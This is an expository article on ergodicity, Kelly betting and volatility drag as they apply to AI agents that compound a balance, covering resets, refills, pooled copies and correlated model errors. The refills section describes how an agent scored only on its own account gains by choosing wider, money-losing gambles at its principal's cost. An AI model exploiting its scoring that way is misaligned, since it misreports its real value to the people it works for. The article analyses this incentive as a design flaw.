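# When an AI agent's returns compound enough for ergodicity and Kelly arguments to apply

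## Additive and multiplicative returns, and why the average can mislead

The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a repeated favourable bet. Ergodicity, an older idea from statistical mechanics, means that a system's average over a long time equals the average over many parallel copies of it. Both ideas matter when gains and losses multiply a sum that the bettor carries forward, because a bet with a positive expected value can then impoverish almost everyone who keeps taking it.

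The warning comes up for AI agents, meaning programs that act over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation (the principal), for instance by trading, ordering stock or calling other software. Some of these agents have a balance, which is a quantity such as money, inventory or a budget of computing time that carries over from one round of work to the next. Whether the warning applies to an agent depends on how its gains and losses relate to its balance, as the example of a single coin shows.

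### One coin, two games

A player starts with 100 units and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. In the additive game, heads adds 50 units and tails removes 40, whatever the balance. In the multiplicative game, heads adds 50% of the current balance and tails removes 40% of it. The first toss leaves 150 or 60 units in either game. The games differ from the second toss onward, because the size of a gain or loss depends on earlier results only in the multiplicative game. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) analyses both versions of this coin toss, with a starting balance of one dollar.

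The multiplicative game adds 50% to the balance on heads and removes 40% on tails, so two tosses turn 100 units into 225, 90, 90 or 36, each equally likely. The mean of the four is 110.25, which is growth of 5% a round, yet three of the four outcomes are below the starting balance. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues draw the same tree in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) and note that the share of winning outcomes keeps shrinking towards zero as play goes on. This happens because a long run has about as many heads as tails, and one head with one tail multiplies the balance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical balance loses about 5% a round while the expected balance gains 5%.

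The gap soon becomes very large. After 100 tosses, the expected balance is about 13,150 units, while the median is about half a unit. Only 14% of runs end with more than they started with. More than half of the expected balance comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which make up fewer than two in 100,000.

The additive game uses the same coin with the same odds but has no such gap. Each toss adds 5 units on average, so the expected balance after 100 tosses is 600, and a run with 50 heads and 50 tails also ends at 600. If the balance can go below zero along the way, 86% of runs finish ahead.

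### Time average, ensemble average and ergodicity

The ensemble average is the mean over many parallel runs at one moment. It approaches the expected value as the number of runs grows. The time average is the mean along one run over a long time. Peters and Gell-Mann treat a quantity as ergodic when its expected value is constant and its time average converges to that value with probability one.

In the additive game, the gain per round passes this test. The mean gain per round is very close to 5 units whether a million players toss once or one player tosses a million times. So a player who chooses bets by expected gain also chooses well for the long run.

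In the multiplicative game, the expected gain in units grows every round because it is 5% of a growing expected balance. In a single run, however, the balance shrinks towards zero, and so does the average gain per round. The gain in units is therefore not ergodic in this game. The balance is also not ergodic in either game, because its expected value keeps changing. So it makes little sense to ask whether an agent's work "is ergodic" without naming the quantity.

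Peters and Gell-Mann regard additive dynamics as unrealistic for personal wealth, because a millionaire and a pauper are not equally likely to gain $10,000. They accept additive dynamics as an approximation when the stakes are tiny compared with the wealth. Their judgement is about people's money, and the mathematics does not determine whether additive or multiplicative dynamics describe a given agent's work.

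Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train agents by reward, also apply the word "ergodic" to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. They call such a process ergodic if, under any fixed policy, it settles into a single set of states, each reachable from the others. Ergodicity of rewards is a different property that concerns the two averages. The guarantee that well-connected states provide does not cover rewards like the coin's, which depend on what the agent has already accumulated.

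### Why the logarithm

The law of large numbers states that the average of many independent draws settles on the expected value. It works on sums. The multiplicative game produces a product, in which the starting balance takes a factor of 1.5 or 0.6 at every toss, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

ln(final balance) = ln(starting balance) + ln(factor 1) + ln(factor 2) + …

Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative game into an additive one, because heads adds 0.405 to the logarithm of the balance and tails subtracts 0.511, whatever the balance. The law of large numbers therefore applies. The average change in the logarithm per round, called the growth rate, is (0.405 − 0.511) / 2 = −0.053, and it is ergodic. It corresponds to multiplying the balance by e^(−0.053), or about 0.949, per round, the same factor as before.

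Luck matters less as the tosses accumulate, because the downward drift grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. After 1,000 tosses, the logarithm has fallen by about 53 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, up from 0.458 for a single toss.

The expected balance grows at ln 1.05, or 0.049 a round, while the growth rate is −0.053. The difference of about 0.10 is the volatility drag, the amount by which fluctuations lower the growth rate below the growth of the expected balance. For moderate swings, the drag is roughly half the variance of the percentage change. The additive game has no such drag. If its +50 and −40 became +500 and −490, a player with unlimited credit would still average 5 units a round in the long run, though the balance would swing much more along the way.

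Daniel Bernoulli introduced the logarithm to this subject as a claim about psychology. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), he argued that the value a person places on a small gain is inversely proportional to what that person already owns, which makes utility logarithmic. By his rule, someone with 100 ducats who stakes half of them on a fair even-money bet holds a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats. Kelly derived the logarithm from communication theory in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He showed that if a gambler receives tips over a noisy wire and bets at fair odds, the fastest possible growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the wire's rate of information transmission. Kelly said this didn't depend on how the gambler values money, but on the fact that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". He compared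 only gamblers who bet the same fractions of their capital every time. Leo Breiman removed that restriction in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) and proved that, in the long run, no strategy does substantially better than maximising the expected logarithm. Peters and Gell-Mann later treated the logarithm as the transformation that yields an ergodic quantity under multiplicative returns, which requires no utility function, though whether this gives anyone a reason to maximise growth remains in dispute.

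### How much of the balance to stake

So far the player has exposed the whole balance to every toss. Suppose instead that the player stakes a share f of it and keeps the rest aside. Heads now multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The growth rate is the average of the two logarithms:

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The growth rate g is largest when 0.1f − 0.2f² is largest. This happens at f = 0.25, where the slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero. The Kelly fraction for this coin is therefore 25% of the balance, which gives a growth rate of ½ ln 1.0125, or about 0.6% a round. Growth falls back to zero at f = 0.5, where 0.1f = 0.2f².

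| Share staked | Factor on heads | Factor on tails | Expected balance, per round | Typical balance, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.96 | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 25% | 1.125 | 0.90 | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 | +2.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.70 | +3.75% | −1.9% |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 | +5% | −5.1% |

The expected balance rises with each row of the table. Anyone who maximises it will stake everything and tend to lose money. Baumann and colleagues describe agents, trained on this game by a standard method, that also ended with less than they started with. The drag grows roughly with the square of the stake, while the expected gain grows only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain point each extra unit staked lowers growth. Breiman credits the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that a favourable game has a critical share, which is 50% for this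 coin. The fortune grows without limit if the share staked is below that level and goes to zero if it is above.

The same steps give a general formula. If a bet gains a fraction b of the stake with probability p, and loses a fraction a of it with probability q = 1 − p, the growth-maximising share is

f = p/a − q/b

which for the coin is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.25. When a loss takes the whole stake and a win doubles it, a and b are both 1 and the formula shrinks to p − q. A negative result means that the bet is unfavourable and the right stake is nothing.

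### Ruin

The coin can never take the balance to zero, because a loss always leaves 60% of it (setting aside the smallest unit of money), but many real bets can. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, the statistician Thomas Ferguson considers a gambler who may bet once a day for 20 days, with a two-thirds chance of doubling the stake and a one-third chance of losing it. Staking everything each day maximises the expected fortune, at 315 times the starting sum, but leaves the gambler with nothing in 99.97% of cases. Staking a third of the fortune each day, the fraction given by the Kelly formula, produces a growth rate of 0.057 a day.

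A balance of zero, called ruin, is an absorbing state here, meaning that the gambler cannot leave it, because they have nothing left to stake. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who maximises the growth rate refuses any stake that could lose the whole balance, however small the chance or large the prize.

Ruin can make the two averages differ even without compounding. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot; the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed and stop earning.

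But the expected value is misleading in this example only because it covers a single trip. When the expected points are added up over many trips, allowing for the chance that the robot no longer exists, the safe route has the higher total from about the 23rd trip. A longer horizon does not help with the multiplicative coin, because staking everything maximises the expected balance after any number of tosses. An agent can therefore have a good reason to avoid ruin even when its returns are additive and the Kelly formula does not apply.

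### What the derivation assumes

The law of large numbers needs many repetitions when the edge is modest. At the 25% stake, the coin's expected accumulated growth takes about 320 tosses to equal one standard deviation of the random variation in that growth, and after 100 tosses about three runs in ten are still below their starting wealth. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich.

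The player must also know the odds. A player who believed that this coin lands heads 56% of the time would stake 52%, which is over the critical share, and the balance would slowly shrink. Ferguson shows that even when the odds change between bets, a bettor who wants the highest expected logarithm can apply the formula to each bet using the current chance of winning, without considering later bets.

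The remaining conditions are that the balance carries over, so that a loss today leaves less to work with tomorrow, and that the stakes scale with the balance. Kelly named reinvesting profits and controlling the size of the bet as the essential requirements of his theory. In his example of a case without reinvestment, a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. Even if he plays for as long as he likes and knows the odds perfectly, last week's result has no effect on this week's dollar, so Kelly advises him to put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected value.

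## Identifying the balance that carries over: resets, refills and pooled copies

Kelly's gambler bets one dollar a week and his winnings go to his household, whose savings may compound even though his betting doesn't. So anyone who wants to apply a growth argument to an agent has to establish what carries over from one round to the next, and whose it is, before measuring anything.

### The agent's account and the principal's wealth

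The agent's account is the money, stock or budget that the agent can draw on. The principal's wealth is everything the principal owns, including that account. The two are equal when a sole trader hands an agent the whole business, but the account is much smaller than the principal's wealth when a bank gives an agent a few thousand dollars.

Suppose a principal with 10,000 units gives an agent 100 of them to play the multiplicative coin game (+50% or −40% of the stake). If the agent stakes the whole account in each of 100 rounds, the account compounds fully and its median final balance is half a unit. The principal still has about 9,900 units. A single toss with all 100 units at stake changes the principal's wealth by +0.5% or −0.4%. The volatility drag on that wealth is about 0.001% a round, compared with an expected gain of 0.05%. Peters and Gell-Mann accept additive returns as an approximation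 in this situation.

A principal who wants the fastest growth of total wealth may not want the agent to apply the Kelly fraction to the account alone. Over the 100 rounds, the expected logarithm of the principal's wealth rises by about 0.032 if the agent stakes the whole account every time and by about 0.023 if it stakes 25%. Staking everything does better because of the lucky runs. With 62 heads, the account grows about 307-fold and the principal's wealth quadruples, while an ordinary run costs the principal only 1%. After such a lucky run, however, the account holds three quarters of the principal's wealth, so staking all of it again would risk far more than the 25% of total wealth that maximises growth. Because the Kelly fraction is a share of total wealth, an account that starts small can grow large enough for the fraction to matter, even if nobody decided to enlarge it.

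### Losses that never enter the account

Some losses fall on people who own no part of the account. An agent may push down a price that others have to sell at, or damage another firm's records, but this doesn't change its balance unless somebody makes the principal pay. The Kelly formula includes only the gains and losses on the stake. If every 100 units staked on the coin also cost a bystander 10 units, the bettor and the bystander together would lose 5 units on average, but the Kelly fraction would still be 25%.

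*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models wealth-management agents that share market data and risk models. Their combined orders move prices, which feed back into each agent's risk check. A sale that looks prudent for one client can therefore set off sales for others and add to the damage outside that client's account.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which large language models (AI systems that work with text) traded alongside participants who placed random orders. The experimenters knew the asset's true value, which jumped twice during 100 rounds. With a reliable signal of that value, prices were more accurate when more of the traders were language models. In a second experiment, every agent received the same eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%.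 When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Whoever trades at the wrong price bears the cost of such an error, and some of the agents may even gain from it. The study had only three runs per condition and a single asset, so the size of the effect is less certain than the mechanism.

### Resets

Many agents work in episodes, such as a trading day or a simulated game. Suppose the account is reset to 100 units at the start of each episode, and the agent's principal keeps any profit and covers any loss. The stakes in one episode then don't depend on the result of the last. Returns still compound within an episode, but results add across episodes, and by the law of large numbers the average result per episode approaches its expected value as the number of episodes grows.

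With long episodes, the average across episodes can take an extremely long time to approach its expected value, because the mean of 100 all-in rounds comes largely from the very rare runs with 71 or more heads. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the luckiest typically has about 66 heads, and only about one batch in ten averages at least the expected 131 times the starting balance.

Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*, use a simple test of when an average over N runs begins to reflect the expected value. (Geometric Brownian motion is the continuous-time version of the multiplicative game.) They look for the point at which the standard deviation of the average equals its expected value, which happens when

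N + 1 = (mean of the squared balance) / (square of the mean balance)

For the all-in coin, the right-hand side is 1.305/1.1025, or about 1.184, after one round, and each further round multiplies it by the same factor. The required number of episodes therefore grows exponentially with episode length.

| Rounds per episode | Mean result | Median result | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 × start | 0.59 × start | about 4 |
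| 20 | 2.65 × start | 0.35 × start | about 28 |
| 50 | 11.5 × start | 0.07 × start | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 131 × start | 0.005 × start | about 21 million |

This test is lenient, because an average whose standard deviation is as large as its mean is a poor estimate. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean takes 100 times as many episodes. The stake matters as much as the episode length. With a stake of 25% of the balance, two or three episodes of 100 rounds are enough to pass the lenient test.

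However, the principal can profit from resets long before the average result gets near the expected value. A single all-in episode of 100 rounds ends ahead 14% of the time. Over 20 such episodes, each starting with a fresh 100 units, the chance of an overall profit is about 60%, because 59 heads in one episode is enough to return nearly 20 times its stake. So for a principal who can afford 20 episodes, the median of one episode is too low a guide and the expected value is much too high.

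All of this depends on the principal keeping the profit. In the model that Stojkoski and colleagues study, resets return the balance to its starting value at random times, and any gain is lost. The balance settles into a stable distribution but remains non-ergodic. Its growth rate along a single run tends to zero, while the expected balance can keep rising if resets are rare. For the all-in coin, the expected balance stays bounded only if resets come more often than once in 21 rounds on average. When an account resets, something else of value may carry over, such as a credit limit or a list of customers, and it may compound.

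### Refills

A refill replaces losses but leaves gains in the account. Suppose the principal replaces every loss in full after each toss. Heads still multiplies the account by 1 + 0.5f, where f is the share staked, but tails now leaves it unchanged. The account's growth rate becomes ½ ln(1 + 0.5f), which doesn't depend on the size of the loss and keeps rising with f up to a stake of 100%.

The same thing happens with a losing game. If tails removes 60% instead, the average toss loses 5% of the stake. With a full stake and full refills, the expected balance of the account still grows from 100 to about 8,670 units in 20 rounds, while the principal can expect to pay in about 10,290 units. The agent's record would look excellent judged by the account alone, but the account and the refills together show an expected loss of about 1,715 units.

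Refills also reward wider swings. If the agent starts with 100 units and tosses that losing coin once, its account gains 25 on average and the principal pays 30. If the possible results become +80 and −90, the combined average loss is still 5, but the account now gains 40 on average and the principal pays 45. An agent scored only on its account has a reason to prefer the second gamble.

A principal who refills the agent's account only after bankruptcy, as a trading contest might, creates a milder version of the problem. Ruin is then no longer permanent, so even an agent that maximises growth may accept a chance of losing everything. The principal can restore the reason for caution by recording each refill as a debt against the agent's result.

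### Pooling

Copies of an agent can escape much of the volatility drag by sharing. Let each copy stake its whole balance on its own coin, then put all the balances together and divide them equally before the next round. With two copies, a head and a tail leave each with 1.05 times its previous balance. The pair gets two heads a quarter of the time, one of each half the time and two tails a quarter of the time, so the growth rate is

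¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002

With the same coin and stake, two copies that share their balances equally after every round grow at −0.2% a round, compared with −5.3% for a copy on its own. Three copies grow at +1.6% and four at +2.4%. As the number of copies rises, growth approaches ln 1.05, or +4.9%, which is the growth rate of the expected balance. A copy that shares equally with a copy that holds only cash has zero growth, the same as if it had staked half its balance on its own.

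Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive the general result for geometric Brownian motion. If the expected balance grows at rate μ and the fluctuations have size σ, a member of a group of N grows at

μ − σ²/(2N)

so that sharing divides the drag by the number of members. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, had already argued that cooperation emerges more naturally when fluctuations are multiplicative than when they are additive. Peters and Adamou assume that sharing costs nothing, and they note that a real coordinating mechanism can cost more than it gains. They also point out that a member who has just had a lucky round could raise its own expected balance by leaving. That is a problem for agents with different owners. A principal who owns all the accounts can simply move the money.

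Pooling copies reduces the drag on growth only if money moves between them along the way, as when a principal evens out the balances every round. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) studies the average of N runs that never share, and proves that for any finite N this average eventually grows at the rate of a single run. In the paper's simulations of up to 1,024 runs, each doubling of N delayed a visible departure from the expected value by only about 2.7 units of time. A principal who opens ten accounts and only adds them up at the end of the year has therefore just postponed the problem.

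One agent can do the same by splitting its own balance. The online essay *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* compares Alice and Bob, who each have $100 and can make a bet that doubles the stake with 60% probability and otherwise loses it. Alice can buy 100 independent one-dollar tickets, so she stakes everything and usually ends the round with close to $120. Bob can buy only one ticket. His Kelly fraction is 20% of his money, and his long-run growth is about 2% a round, compared with Alice's 20%. But if all of Alice's tickets depended on the same draw, her bet would be equivalent to Bob's.

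### Copies that err together

With perfectly correlated copies, every coin lands the same way, the balances are always equal and there is nothing to share. A thousand copies then lose 5.3% a round, like one. Partial correlation falls in between, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) contains a convenient model of it. With probability ρ all the copies get the same outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. Applied to the all-in coin, this puts the best growth that any number of copies can reach at

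0.049 − 0.101ρ

The second term is the full volatility drag multiplied by ρ. Peters and Adamou find the same pattern for geometric Brownian motion, where the ceiling is μ − σ²ρ/2. The coin's ceiling reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.48. Above that level, no number of copies makes all-in play grow.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on the answers to 50 questions. Each copy started with $100 and carried its wealth over from question to question. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. This is about 1.4 for ten copies and hardly changes between 5 and 40. The same formula applies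 to pooling, because the variance of a pool's returns is the variance of one copy's returns divided by this effective number.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports even closer agreement between copies on rough numerical estimates of the "how many piano tuners" kind. Errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.40 in the study by Begin and colleagues. The table shows what these values would mean if they were correlations between the copies' coins.

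| Group | Correlation | Best growth of the pooled all-in coin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 0 | +4.9% |
| Different models, Begin and colleagues | 0.40 | +0.8% |
| Different models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | −1.1% |
| Copies of one model, Begin and colleagues | 0.70 | −2.2% |
| Copies of one model, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | −4.3% |
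| Identical outcomes | 1 | −5.3% |

That assumption may well not hold, because both studies compare answers to the same questions, and models tend to fail together on the hard ones. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models read their teammates in the card game Hanabi. A statistical model that included only each teammate's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Copies that work on unrelated tasks don't face the same hard case at the same time, so their returns may be much less correlated than these figures suggest. Returns can also be more correlated than errors, because copies that hold the same share lose together when it falls, even if they bought it for unrelated reasons. A principal therefore needs to know the correlation of the copies' returns, and error correlations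 are only a warning that it might be high.

The evidence on trading behaviour bears a little more directly on returns. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. What remained was correlated enough across models that averaging over any number of them would still leave about half of a single model's variance. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

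Using a different supplier is therefore a weaker remedy than it sounds. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Unlike Ross and colleagues, they found that sharing a provider had an effect, but accurate models had more similar errors even across providers and designs. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that judged how prediction markets should resolve had error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against counting providers or model families as a measure of independence.

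Giving the copies different instructions makes their errors somewhat less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making the sampling more random also lowered the correlation, though accuracy fell somewhat when they spread the copies over a wide range of settings. They attribute much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training step that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models with 70 billion parameters, that step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows why varied prompts can't remove all of the correlation, since any error common to every copy of the base model remains however many copies one adds.

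Correlated copies can still gain from pooling if they stake only part of the balance. At a correlation of 0.70, the best stake on the coin for a very large pool is about 36% of the balance, and the pool then grows about 0.9% a round. A single copy at its own best stake of 25% grows 0.6%.

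## Testing whether gains and losses scale with the balance, and by how much

Once the principal knows which balance carries over, they can use the agent's record to determine whether returns on it compound. The record needs only the balance at the start of each round and the change during the round. The principal has to check both whether changes grow in proportion to the balance and whether they are big enough for compounding to matter while the agent is at work. Perfectly multiplicative returns can still be too small for compounding to make a noticeable difference.

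### The slope test

Suppose that the typical size of a change depends on a power of the balance x:

size of change = k × x^η, so that ln(size of change) = ln k + η ln x

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this relationship is a straight line with slope η. The slope is 0 in the additive coin game and 1 in the multiplicative game, where a balance ten times as large changes by ten times as much.

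It is best to sort the rounds into groups with similar balances, calculate the standard deviation of the changes in each group, and plot that against the balance. Using individual changes instead is awkward because a change of zero has no logarithm.

Slopes between 0 and 1 are common enough to need an interpretation. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, describe a family of processes with fluctuations proportional to x^η, which includes additive returns (η = 0) and multiplicative returns (η = 1). At η = ½, the square root of the balance replaces the logarithm used for multiplicative returns. If the square root rises by a steady amount per round on average, the balance grows with the square of time, faster than linearly but much slower than exponentially.

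A balance made up of many independent parts gives a slope of ½. If a business has N similar shops with unrelated results, the standard deviation of their combined result grows only with the square root of N. Real companies fall between this case and full proportionality. *Scaling behavior in economics* starts from Gibrat's law, that a company's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. The average growth rate roughly follows this law, but its fluctuations are smaller for larger companies. *Statistical models for company growth* reports that the standard deviation of the growth rate falls as size to the power −0.18, over sizes spanning a factor of a million. The absolute change is the growth rate times the size, so the slope for its standard deviation is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

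Researchers have not settled why the slope is so far above ½. A popular explanation is that a few products or customers dominate a company's sales, so it is less diversified than it looks. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) confirms the scaling but finds this explanation unconvincing, and offers early evidence that larger companies move more closely with the whole economy. The data compare different companies, so a single growing business may not follow the same pattern. If it did, a hundredfold increase in its balance would divide its percentage swings by about 2.3 and its volatility drag by about 5.

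### Fixed income and caps

For some balances no single slope is right, because the slope changes with the level. One such case is a proportional return plus a fixed income:

next balance = x × (1 + f r) + c

Here f is the share staked, r the return per unit staked, and c the income per round. With a 10% stake on the coin and an income of 10 units, the next change is +15 or +6 at a balance of 100, and +510 or −390 at 10,000. The root-mean-square change has a slope of about 0.2 at a balance of 100 and 0.93 at 1,000, so anyone who plots the raw changes will mistake a small account for an additive one. But the standard deviation of the changes is 4.5% of the balance at every level, so its slope is exactly 1. This is another reason to plot standard deviations, or to subtract known deposits first.

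The income matters most when the bets lose money in the long run. If the player bets the whole balance on the coin each round, the growth rate without income is −5.3% a round. An income of 10 units a round stops the decline, because a balance of at least 25 units can never fall below 25 (0.6 × 25 + 10 = 25). The balance then settles into a stable distribution and its long-run growth rate is zero, although the expected balance still rises by more than 5% a round. A principal who pays a steady allowance into an agent's account could watch it for years without noticing that the agent's bets were losing money. If the bets have a positive growth rate, the income gradually becomes negligible and the balance grows at the same long-run rate as it would without income.

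The other common mixture is a proportional return with a cap on the amount staked:

next balance = x + r × min(f x, K)

An agent may run out of customers, or find that larger orders move the price against it. With a full stake on the coin and a cap K of 1,000 units, the slope is 1 up to a balance of 1,000 and 0 beyond it. Below the cap, the typical balance shrinks by about 5% a round. Well above it, the player gains 50 units a round on average and suffers no drag. Two agents with the same rules and the same coin can therefore need opposite advice because one has 500 units and the other 50,000. (A business with a cap gets a full calculation later.)

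Where the slope is below 1, a mistake about the form also matters less as the balance grows. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, compare a gamble that adds 10 or 100 units with equal probability and an option that adds a fixed amount for certain. An agent that maximises the expected balance takes the gamble if the certain amount is below 55. If the agent instead maximises the expected logarithm of the balance, even though the returns are additive, the threshold is about 48.3 at a balance of 100, 54.0 at 1,000 and 54.9 at 10,000. Price and Connaughton show that such agents come to agree as they get richer throughout a family of gambles running from additive to multiplicative, except at the fully multiplicative end, where the disagreement persists.

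### Ergodicity transformations

The logarithm turns multiplicative returns into additive ones. Peters and Adamou use the term "ergodicity transformation" for a function of the balance that does this for a given process. The change per round in the transformed balance is ergodic, like the gain in units in the additive game.

They find the function by stretching the scale where fluctuations are small and compressing it where they are large. If b(x) is the size of the fluctuations at balance x, the transformation is

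v(x) = ∫ dx / b(x)

up to a constant factor. When b is constant, v is the balance itself. When b is proportional to x, v is the logarithm, and when b is proportional to √x, v is 2√x.

This makes the fluctuations equally large everywhere, but the average change must also be the same everywhere, and there is no freedom left to arrange that. For processes in continuous time, Peters and Adamou derive the condition

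a(x) = b(x) × (C + b′(x)/2)

where a(x) is the average change per unit of time, b′ is the slope of b, and C is a constant. A proportional return plus a fixed income fails the condition. Its fluctuations are σx, which makes the right-hand side proportional to x, while the left-hand side is μx + c. The two agree only if the income c is zero. The capped process fails as well. Below the cap (with a full stake), the transformed balance rises on average by μ − σ²/2 per unit of time. Above the cap it rises by μ, because the drag is gone, and no single constant C fits both. So neither of these ordinary business situations has an ergodicity transformation of this kind. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, simply assume that one exists for the rewards they study.

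For most agents nobody knows a(x) and b(x) in advance. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, estimate a transformation from the record of a run, in two steps:

1. Plot the logarithm of each squared change against the balance before it, and fit a smooth curve. They use LOESS, a method that fits many small regressions, each to neighbouring points. Working with the logarithm ensures that the estimated squared change is positive.
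2. Convert the curve back from logarithms, take the square root to get the size of a change at each balance, and integrate one over that size. The result is the estimated transformation.

The first step is similar to the slope test, except that the line may curve. The procedure, when applied to a run of the all-in coin, gave a transformation good enough to train an agent that usually won.

The procedure uses squared changes in place of the formula's variance. Baumann and colleagues chose them because the average change varies with the balance, and estimating it would be another problem. They show that squared changes are approximately proportional to the variance, but the proof assumes that an ergodicity transformation exists. With a fixed income, no such transformation exists, and the approximation fails badly at low balances, where the squared changes come mostly from the income. The estimated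 transformation would then be nearly linear, even though the fluctuations are proportional to the balance.

In their 2026 review of the field, Baumann and colleagues add that the method needs a complete run of returns before it can start, and that outside simple games the right transformation may vary with the agent's situation and actions. They also list a principled empirical measure of non-ergodicity as an open problem, so a principal has no accepted way to measure how non-ergodic an agent's work is. The slope can't serve as that measure, because additive returns can be non-ergodic too. In a variant of their delivery-robot example, the robot may work in either a small town or a big city, and its risk of destruction differs between them. The average over the two places describes neither, whatever the slope. Rewards can also drift because other agents are learning at the same time.

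### How the slope test can mislead

The slope is hard to estimate if the balance hardly moves. If returns follow a normal distribution centred on zero, getting a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough to tell a slope of 0 from a slope of 1, takes about 40 rounds when the balance typically varies by a factor of two either way. It takes about 2,000 rounds when the balance varies by only 10% either way. Agents with small stakes are therefore the hardest to classify, though the answer also matters least for them.

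Changing stakes are a more serious problem, because the agent chooses them. The change in the balance is the stake times the return per unit staked, so the slope is a sum:

slope of the changes = slope of the stake + slope of the return per unit staked

An agent that always bets 10 units on the multiplicative coin has a slope of 0, even though it could bet a share of its balance instead. An agent that stakes 25 units at a balance of 100 and 50 units at a balance of 400 has a slope of ½. An agent that stakes 10% of a balance of 100 and later 50% of a balance of 200 has a slope of 3.3, because the size of its changes grows tenfold while its balance only doubles. The stake and the return per unit staked are therefore worth plotting separately. If the stake alone produces the slope, a new instruction to the agent can change it immediately. If the return per unit staked falls as the balance grows,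 the limit is in the market or the task.

A change in conditions can also distort the slope. If an account doubles from 100 to 200 units just as its market becomes twice as volatile, the changes become four times as large and the slope comes out at 2. A widely cited study from 1992 concluded that the volatility of interest rates rises with their level to the power 1.5. In *The Elasticity of Interest Rate Volatility* (1998), Robert Bliss and David Smith re-examined that result, allowing for a temporary shift between October 1979 and September 1982, when the Federal Reserve was conducting a policy experiment. They found strong evidence of a break, and support for a square-root process, which has a slope of ½. Those three unusual years had made a relationship much weaker than proportional look much stronger than proportional. For the same reason, a test of an agent's record should compare only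 rounds that took place under similar conditions.

*KMTEST* (Roudane, 2025) is software for two formal tests that help choose between a series and its logarithm. Kobayashi and McAleer published the tests in 1999 for series in which shocks have permanent effects. But Yoon (2004), in *The performance of the tests of linear and logarithmic transformations*, found them severely biased when the persistence of shocks varies at random. Inspecting a plot period by period is probably more reliable than a single test result.

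### How large the drag is

A slope near 1 establishes only that the returns compound. How much the compounding matters depends on the size of the swings, and a short derivation shows how. Let r be the return per unit staked, with mean m and variance s². If the agent stakes a share f, each round multiplies the balance by 1 + f r. For moderate swings,

ln(1 + f r) ≈ f r − f² r²/2

The average of r² is s² + m². The mean is usually small compared with the spread (for the coin, m² is 0.0025 and s² is 0.2025), so m² can be left out. The average of the whole expression is then

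growth rate ≈ f m − f² s²/2

The first term is the expected gain and the second is the volatility drag. The growth rate is highest where the slope m − f s² is zero, so the Kelly fraction is about m/s². For the coin this gives 0.247, close to the exact 0.25. Dividing the drag by the gain gives

drag / expected gain ≈ f s²/(2m) = f / (2 × Kelly fraction)

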